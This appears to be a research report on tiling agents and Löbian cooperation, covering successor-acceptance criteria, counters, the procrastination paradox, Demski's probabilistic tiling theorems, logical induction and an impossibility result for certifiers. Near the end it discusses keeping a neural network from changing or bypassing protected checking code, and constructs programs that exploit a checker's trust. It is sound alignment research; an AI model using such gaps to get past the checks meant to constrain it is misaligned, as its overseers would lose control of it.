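An opponent F reads M's text, and M may then replace itself, perhaps several times, before it moves. For any program N that might run in M's place, call the move it makes if it accepts no successor its *own move*. Define K by

> K(N) ↔ N's own move is to cooperate, and for every successor Y that N accepts, □K(Y).

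F cooperates exactly when PA proves K(M). If a program never replaces itself, K just states that it cooperates, so F treats it as FairBot would. M proceeds as follows:

1. It searches for a PA proof that F cooperates. If there is none, it defects and accepts no successor.
2. If someone proposes a successor N, M searches for a PA proof of K(N). If it finds one, it hands over to N.
3. Otherwise it cooperates.

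Let B be the sentence "F cooperates". PA proves these lines:

1. K(M) ↔ M's own move is to cooperate, because M's code accepts N only if □K(N), so the other half of K(M) holds automatically.
2. K(M) ↔ □B, from line 1 and the rest of M's code.
3. B ↔ □K(M), from F's code.
4. □(K(M) ∧ B) → (K(M) ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. K(M) ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

Now suppose someone proposes DefectBot. Its own move is to defect, so PA refutes K(DefectBot) and, being consistent, doesn't prove it. M therefore refuses DefectBot and cooperates, and both players get 2. In the previous section the same proposal lowered both players' payoffs by a point, because the opponent needed a proof that M would refuse it. K(M) implies only that M accepts no successor without a proof, which is provable in PA from M's code, and not that M refuses DefectBot.

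M can also hand over to a copy of itself that will face the same proposal, provided that the copy's search about F still concerns M's text, which is what F read. PA proves K of the copy by the same argument, so no stronger theory is needed. Because K(M) covers every possible successor, F needs no information about which one will be proposed. The proposal can arrive after F has read M, whereas a FairBot had to defect against the program that waited for a password.

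No finite line of successors can exploit F. Suppose F cooperates. Then PA proves K(M), and since PA is sound, K(M) is true. If M accepts M₁, then PA proves K(M₁), so K(M₁) is true, and so on. The last program in the line keeps its code and makes its own move, which K guarantees is to cooperate.

M is unexploitable too, because neither it nor any successor can cooperate until M has found a proof that F does. Without that first search, somebody could propose CooperateBot to M in a match against DefectBot. PA proves K(CooperateBot), so M would hand over and get 0. (The M of the previous section has this weakness.)

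Both players can use the criterion at the same time. Let M₁ and M₂ each cooperate only on a proof of the other's K, and accept a successor only on a proof of the successor's K. Then K(M₁) ↔ □K(M₂) and K(M₂) ↔ □K(M₁), and K(M₁) and K(M₂) both follow by Löb's theorem.

Limited proof searches no longer force M's budget to shrink from one successor to the next. Suppose that M and F test each other with budgets of k symbols and M tests successors with a budget of j symbols, while the □ in K's definition has no limit. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then gives cooperation for all sufficiently large k. A proof of K for a copy of M consists mostly of the proof that F cooperates, whose length grows only like a power of log k. If j is large enough for the proof of K, the copy can use the same j. The unknown length of consistency proofs doesn't matter, because no step requires a proof that a search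 fails.

M can accept successors that test their *opponent* in PA+1, because a PA proof of B is also a PA+1 proof. But it rejects a successor that tests its own *successors* in PA+1, because PA would have to prove that anything with a PA+1 proof of K also has a PA proof of K. For DefectBot, this again amounts to proving □□⊥ → □⊥.

The criterion's main drawback is that opponents have to adopt it. If M's code contains the DefectBot proposal, M and an ordinary FairBot still defect against each other.

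### Handing over forever

F's protection has a gap when the line never ends. Let H be a program whose own move is to cooperate but which always hands over to an exact copy of itself. The instruction to cooperate is in H's code, but H never reaches it. By the definition of K,

> K(H) ↔ □K(H).

This is Henkin's sentence, so PA proves it. F therefore cooperates with H, which never moves. If the rules count a missing move as defection, H's owner gets 3 and F gets 0.

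A program game can exclude programs that never halt, but a line of successors starting from M can also go on forever. If M's code proposes a copy of M, and every copy proposes another, each one proves K of the next and hands over, so none of them ever acts. This does no harm in the chocolate problem, where a line wins as long as no program in it ever refuses chocolate, but in the dilemma some program eventually has to act.

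Eliezer Yudkowsky described a version of the problem in a 2013 note called *The procrastination paradox*. In Fallenstein and Soares's telling, an agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent waits. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

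Fallenstein and Soares formalize the procrastination paradox with an agent whose default action is to press the button. A separate component may suggest another action, which the agent takes if the suggestion comes with a proof that the action is at least as good as the default. Pressing has value 1, and waiting has whatever value the agent's next choice has. If the agent's theory assumes that its own theorems are true, the agent can prove that waiting is just as good as pressing, but Löb's theorem shows that such a theory is inconsistent. If the agent instead uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the proof fails and the agent presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as what solves the paradox in ZFC, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

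They also report that it does return, in almost the same form, in a system by Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities to get around the obstacle. Under K, it can return in a milder form. PA is still sound, so it never proves that H will move. F is at risk only because K doesn't require a move.

A counter that falls at each rewrite closes the gap. Let each program N carry a natural number n, and change the definition to

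> K(N, n) ↔ N's own move is to cooperate, and whenever N accepts a successor Y with counter m, both m < n and □K(Y, m) hold.

M gives its successor a counter one lower than its own, and accepts no successor once its own counter is 0. The proof of mutual cooperation is otherwise unchanged. If H passes its counter on unchanged, PA refutes K(H, n), so F defects and M refuses H as a successor. If H lowers its counter each time, it eventually reaches 0 and must cooperate. Soundness now guarantees that M's line of successors ends after at most n handovers, so F is unexploitable without further assumptions about the line's length.

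The designer again has to limit the number of rewrites in advance, but the limit can be very high, since a counter of 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 101 digits. The test from the previous section would have required 10¹⁰⁰ successively weaker theories to allow that many rewrites.

The designer doesn't have to fix the number in advance. The counter can start at ω, a value larger than every natural number, and M can replace it with any natural number at the first handover. The line of successors must still end, because the counter can then fall only finitely many times, but the original text sets no limit on how long the line will be.

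### Trusting proofs about an unspecified number of steps

The K criterion keeps PA and weakens what a program has to prove. Benja Fallenstein instead looked for theories that would let an agent trust its successors more without contradiction. Fallenstein and Soares report one of his results, an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each theory trusts the next. An agent can therefore keep rewriting itself, moving to the next theory in the sequence each time.

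The trust covers only sentences of the form "for all ℓ, ψ(k, ℓ)", where a computer can check ψ for any given k and ℓ. This includes "Up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world" but not "Somebody eventually presses the button", so an agent can't use this trust to justify procrastination.

Fallenstein and Soares show that some goals that seem to involve an infinite future can still fit the form. Suppose an agent wants to maximise a sum of future rewards, each between 0 and 1 and weighted by fixed discount factors that shrink over time. The weighted rewards after time t can't add up to more than the sum of the remaining discount factors. The agent can therefore restate "this rewrite is at least as good as the default" as a claim about all finite stretches of time, which a computer can check one by one.

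Fallenstein's other proposal, parametric polymorphism, lets the agent and all its successors use the same theory. The version below applies the idea to the chocolate problem and is worked out here. Let T be PA with a new constant κ, which stands for some natural number that the axioms don't specify. For every formula φ, T also has the axiom

> if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

So T trusts its own proofs, but only after lowering κ by one. This escapes Löb's theorem, because T's theorems are true whatever number κ stands for:

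- If κ is 0, the new axioms hold because their condition κ > 0 is false.
- Suppose that all T's theorems are true when κ is n. If T proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true, which is exactly what the new axiom requires when κ is n + 1. So T's theorems are also true when κ is n + 1.

Now let X take the chocolate and accept Y if T proves Safe(Y, κ), the statement that Y can't lose in κ steps or fewer. T can then prove Safe(X, κ). If κ is 0, this is immediate, because Safe(Y, 0) holds for every program Y. Otherwise, every Y that X accepts must satisfy Safe(Y, κ − 1). The new axiom guarantees this, because X accepts Y only if T proves Safe(Y, κ). X therefore accepts its own copy, and so does any other program with the same rule.

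According to a comment in the discussion of *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, an agent of this kind never discovers anything about κ, and can always accept another like itself. On this account, the line need not end in practice with some program discovering that κ has run out. Each program in the line uses the same T and starts again with the same unspecified κ.

T also accepts the corresponding version of the program that Payor's rule refuses. This version acts on a proof in T that T proves Safe(Y, κ). In T, if κ > 0, "T proves that T proves Safe(Y, κ)" implies "T proves Safe(Y, κ)", which implies Safe(Y, κ − 1). The first implication doesn't lower κ, because κ occurs there only inside a quoted sentence.

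The drawback is that T can never prove that κ > 0. If it could, the new axiom with ⊥ as φ would let it prove its own consistency. So when a successor reports a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, X can conclude only that the conjecture is true *if κ > 0*. If X passes on just that conclusion, the program that receives it can conclude only that the conjecture is true if κ > 1.

The same limit applies to promises of safety. T proves that X is safe for κ steps, but it can't prove that X is safe for two steps, since two-step safety would imply that X refuses R and so that T is consistent. In the dilemma, an opponent would have to accept a proof that M's line doesn't defect within κ handovers. Löb's theorem then gives mutual cooperation as it did with K, and no line that ends can exploit the opponent. But H never defects, so it passes this test too, and the players still need a counter to make sure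 that somebody moves.

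## Is trusting a successor the same problem as trusting an opponent?

Payor devised his definition of a good program for choosing successors, and a version of it also convinces opponents. Vladimir Slepnev would expect ideas to carry over in this way. In *Self-modification as a game theory problem* he argues that the two tasks are really one:

1. To cooperate with another program, or to hand over to a successor, a program needs assurance that something as complex as itself will serve its goals.
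2. Plain utility maximization, which predicts the outcome of each option and picks the best, fails at both tasks because a program can't fully understand another that is as powerful as itself.
3. A good theory of cooperation will therefore also be a theory of stable self-modification.

He concludes that a program offered a successor "might as well evaluate it with the same code" that it uses in games. Researchers would then have one problem to solve instead of two, but trusting a successor would be about as hard as trusting an opponent.

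### Complexity and conflicting goals

Complexity matters less than Slepnev's first step suggests. FairBot can prove that an opponent exactly as complex as itself will cooperate. But the program that takes the chocolate exactly when PA is consistent needs only a few lines of code, and PA can't prove that it is a winner. The difficulty arises when a proof would have to establish the consistency of the theory in which the program searches for proofs.

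Being able to build a perfectly knowable successor doesn't give a creator a method for checking whether any two programs are compatible, though one of Slepnev's readers tentatively suggests it would. For example, a program that takes the chocolate and accepts nobody is easy to build and understand, but building it doesn't help anyone judge a program that somebody else wrote.

The failure in the prisoner's dilemma comes from treating the opponent's move as fixed when it depends on which program the player submits. Slepnev's second step gives the wrong reason for this failure, since a player who knew the opponent's move for certain would still defect. A utility maximizer who chooses between programs rather than moves and expects to meet FairBot can do no better than to submit FairBot.

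An opponent also has different goals, which explain the dilemma but not the Löbian obstacle. Suppose each player received the sum of both payoffs. Each would then get 4 if both cooperated, 3 if only one did and 2 if neither did. Cooperating would be better whatever the other player did, so neither would need any assurance. The chocolate problem has no conflict of goals either, but a program that requires a proof that its successor is a winner still rejects its own copy.

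### FairBot's rule applied to a successor

The chocolate problem is one place to try out Slepnev's advice to use the same code for both tasks. In this report's version, program X takes the chocolate and accepts Y if PA proves that Y takes the chocolate *and accepts X*. Two programs with this rule accept each other, by the same argument that shows two FairBots cooperate.

But X chooses successors badly. Suppose Y takes the chocolate and accepts every program. PA proves both facts, so X accepts Y, and Y can then accept a program that refuses the chocolate. X also rejects a safe successor, the program that takes the chocolate and accepts no program, because that successor wouldn't accept X.

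FairBot's rule works in the Prisoner's Dilemma because a player's payoff depends on how the opponent treats that player. After X hands over to its successor Y, X no longer exists, so it doesn't matter how Y would have treated it. Slepnev seems to have seen this difficulty, since he lists "the right analogy between self-modification and game theory" as an open question in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*.

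Payor's definition needed two additions before it worked in the dilemma, and each reflects a difference between the tasks. M had to look for a proof that its opponent would cooperate, because an opponent, unlike a successor, can exploit M. The programs also needed a counter, because a line of successors can put off its move forever, which two programs that play once and always halt can't do.

Slepnev's readers disagree about how much a creator knows about what it creates. One says a creator always knows its creation's goals, and another replies that human parents have at best a hazy idea of their children's. In a program game, a creator has an advantage because it can choose its successor, not because it can inspect it, since players read their opponents' code too. A designer can give the successor a lower counter, a smaller budget or an acceptance rule that can be reasoned about in PA, while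 FairBot has to play against whatever program its opponent submits.

The formal results therefore support a weaker claim than Slepnev's. Löb's theorem can supply the proof both for trusting a successor and for trusting an opponent, but each requires proving a different statement, and a test designed for one can fail for the other.

### Trust without proofs

Demski and colleagues define trust broadly enough to cover both successors and opponents. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. Two PrudentBots cooperate without trusting each other in this sense. Each gets 2, but either would get 3 if it could turn the other into CooperateBot. A program whose successor shares its goals has no such reason to interfere.

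Abram Demski has lost interest in the Löbian approach, as he explains in a reply to a reader of *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), his call for people to work with him on tiling. He thinks that results about probabilities can be strong enough, with solutions that look much less suspicious, and that maximizing expected value describes agents better. He would also rather prove properties of a whole system than prove that every action is safe.

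The agents in Demski's work with Hsia and Rapoport follow *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent picks the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. In one version, the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. If its payoff depends only on its behaviour, this agent never gains by rewriting itself, because some plan without rewriting leads to the same behaviour. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that makes only one decision has no later decisions to trust.

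Their main theorem concerns an agent that chooses separately in each situation. Suppose that action m rewrites the agent so that it will respond with r in some other situation. Let m̂ be an action that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, like a robot that only pretends to solder its own circuits. The proof then runs roughly as follows:

1. The expected value of m equals that of m̂ combined with the response r. This is a fairness assumption.
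2. That value is no higher than the value of the best pair, which combines a present action that rewrites nothing with a response in the other situation.
3. The agent expects at least as much from acting now and then giving *whichever response belongs to the best pair*, even if it doesn't know which response that is. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "Faith in Joint Argmax".
4. The agent is certain that it will follow its own decision rule, and that the rule will select this response. These are two further assumptions.
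5. So some action that rewrites nothing is worth at least as much as m.

The theorem also assumes that each rewrite changes only one response and can't force further rewrites, restrictions that Demski and colleagues call severe. They consider the assumption in line 3 rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing which move it is.

The assumption may hold only approximately. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a follow-up manuscript, shows that if the agent's estimate in line 3 falls short by at most ε, rewriting can look better than not rewriting by at most ε. But these errors might add up over a long line of successors, so the total loss after a thousand handovers could be a thousand times ε.

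The theorem's fairness assumption fails when the agent faces a program that reads source code. A program that cooperates exactly when PA is consistent makes the same moves as CooperateBot, but FairBot defects against it because PA can't prove that it will cooperate. The program gets 0, but it would get 2 if it deleted the consistency check before FairBot read its code. An agent in this position has a good reason to rewrite itself, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

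The 2025 theorem also assumes that rewriting is a separate kind of action whose effects are certain. According to *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, relaxes this by allowing for some chance that *any* action will disrupt the agent's computation. He calls this an incremental improvement.

Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter when agents have to coordinate, and he expects coordination to feature in important tiling results. Standard game theory allows cooperation in many situations, but it usually allows almost any other outcome too, including ones that are bad for everyone. He hopes that Payor's lemma can replace Löb's theorem here and make this kind of cooperation more robust.

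### What logical induction adds

An agent that relies on probabilities needs a reason to trust the probabilities it will assign later. *Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) provides one. A *logical inductor* assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them each day as it calculates further. The probabilities behave like market prices that no trader with limited computing power can exploit for unlimited profit.

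Suppose a logical inductor currently assigns Goldbach's conjecture a low probability. Roughly speaking, it will still assign the conjecture a probability of at least 95% conditional on its future self being more than 95% confident in it. By Löb's theorem, PA has no comparable trust in its own proofs.

This trust has to allow for paradoxical sentences such as "my future self will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the future self gives it exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so the inductor's probability for it, conditional on that, should be close to 0. If the inductor conditions only on the future probability being extremely close to 0.5, its answer is about 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) therefore states the self-trust property for an inductor that has only limited-precision access to its future beliefs.

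The guarantees hold in the long run, and Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor may make finitely many mistakes along the way. A program that irrevocably hands control to a successor may make one of those mistakes at the first handover and be unable to undo it.

Accurate beliefs also don't determine how an agent will act. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. The agent also has to consider what it might believe later. But at any time the inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence describing its complete future beliefs is far longer than any of them. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has proposed a way around this length problem. Demski and Martín Soto built a version of updateless decision theory on logical induction, but Demski and colleagues say that it isn't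 a very good one and that it didn't lead to a tiling theorem.

The self-trust result concerns only an inductor's own future beliefs. The *Abram Demski* page of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, describes a project on when one inductor should trust another. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents the progress of AI.

### A limit on automatic tests

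Giving up proofs does not make it possible to recognise every good successor. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study a *certifier*, a program that reads the current program p and a proposed replacement q, always halts, and either accepts or rejects q. A score J measures how good a program really is, even if no computer can calculate it. A certifier is

- *sound* if it accepts q only when J(q) > J(p), and
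- *complete* if it accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p).

The main theorem uses a simple score, J(p), which is 1 if the program p halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise.

> **Theorem.** No certifier is both sound and complete for this score.

To prove it, let p output 0, so that J(p) = 0. Let q run the certifier on the pair (p, q), then output 0 if the certifier accepts and 1 if it rejects. (Like CliqueBot, q can refer to its own text.) If the certifier accepts q, then J(q) = 0, so it has accepted a program that doesn't improve on p. If it rejects q, then J(q) = 1, so it has rejected an improvement.

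The proof assumes that a candidate may run for any length of time and may contain a copy of the certifier, and that the guarantee must cover every candidate. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result about which properties of programs a computer can decide. They extend their theorem to a program that only has to find one improvement in any list of proposals that contains one. They also show that a certifier that flips coins can't keep its chance of error below one third on every pair.

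As stated, the theorem is about improvements, while the acceptance rules in the chocolate problem only require a successor to be no worse. The proof still works if p outputs 1 instead of 0, a change made for this report. If the certifier then accepts q, the score falls from 1 to 0, and if it rejects q, it has rejected a program as good as p.

The theorem doesn't rule out programs that accept only some good successors. A proof-based rule can be sound by giving up completeness. Moser and colleagues show that any fixed proof-checking test misses infinitely many real improvements. A computer could list every pair (p, q) that such a test accepts, but no computer can list all the real improvements, because each one depends on p never outputting 1. If the test missed only finitely many, adding them to the list of accepted pairs would give a computer a way to list all the real improvements.

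The candidate in their proof is similar to a program Q in the chocolate problem, an example worked out for this report. Q accepts no successors. When offered chocolate, Q queries the oracle about whether PA proves that Q is a winner, then declines the chocolate if there is a proof and accepts it if there isn't. So Q is a winner exactly when PA does not prove that it is, which makes "Q is a winner" a version of Gödel's sentence. Because PA is sound, it has no such proof. Q is therefore a winner, but a program that requires a proof before accepting a successor would reject it. Cooperation between FairBots depends instead on a sentence that a proof would make true.

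Time limits remove the impossibility but introduce another problem. If the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, and the list of proposals is finite, a computer can find an improvement by running every candidate. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that raises this limited score while the true score falls. With ten tasks, for example, the first program solves all ten, but too slowly to score any points. Each update makes the program solve one task quickly and stop solving another. After five updates, the limited score has risen from 0 to 5 and the true score has fallen from 10 to 5. Sound proofs about the true property prevent this decline, because each accepted successor has the property.

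### Are proofs too strict?

A critic could accept all this and still doubt that realistic programs will ever pass a test that requires proof. It may be impossible to prove much about a large neural network, and a program that keeps refusing good successors may fall behind rivals that take more risks.

The number of good successors a program misses matters less than it might seem, because the program needs only one at a time. Whoever proposes a successor can design it to be easy to verify and can supply the proof, and checking a proof takes far less work than searching through every text of the same length. Payor's rule still works when the program checks a supplied proof instead of searching for one. If the program accepts a successor only with a valid proof of goodness, it still accepts only provably good ones, so PA still proves that the program itself is good. FairBot can't replace its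 search in this way, because the argument for its cooperation relies on its cooperating *whenever* a proof exists.

The proof also doesn't have to cover the whole program. A neural network could handle most of the program's tasks while a short piece of ordinary code makes the move in the dilemma and checks the proofs that come with proposed successors. PA could then prove what the program will do in the dilemma without proving anything about the network, as long as the network can't change or bypass that code.

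That condition may be hard to meet. One of Demski's readers suggests research on systems in which the top level stays fixed while the rest learns. Demski replies that a learning algorithm that nobody understands might contain agents with their own views about self-improvement. Somebody would have to prove that the top level stays separate from the rest, or enforce the separation with hardware that the network can't alter.

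Demanding proofs therefore seems reasonable for a narrow commitment, such as cooperating in a specified game, that a short piece of protected code can carry out. It seems much less promising for a broad aim such as acting well in general, which nobody knows how to write as a short piece of code. Less strict tests might be the only ones available for such aims, but their errors accumulate. If a test has a 1% chance of letting a bad successor through at each handover, and the errors are independent, there is about a 63% chance that it lets through at least one in a hundred handovers.
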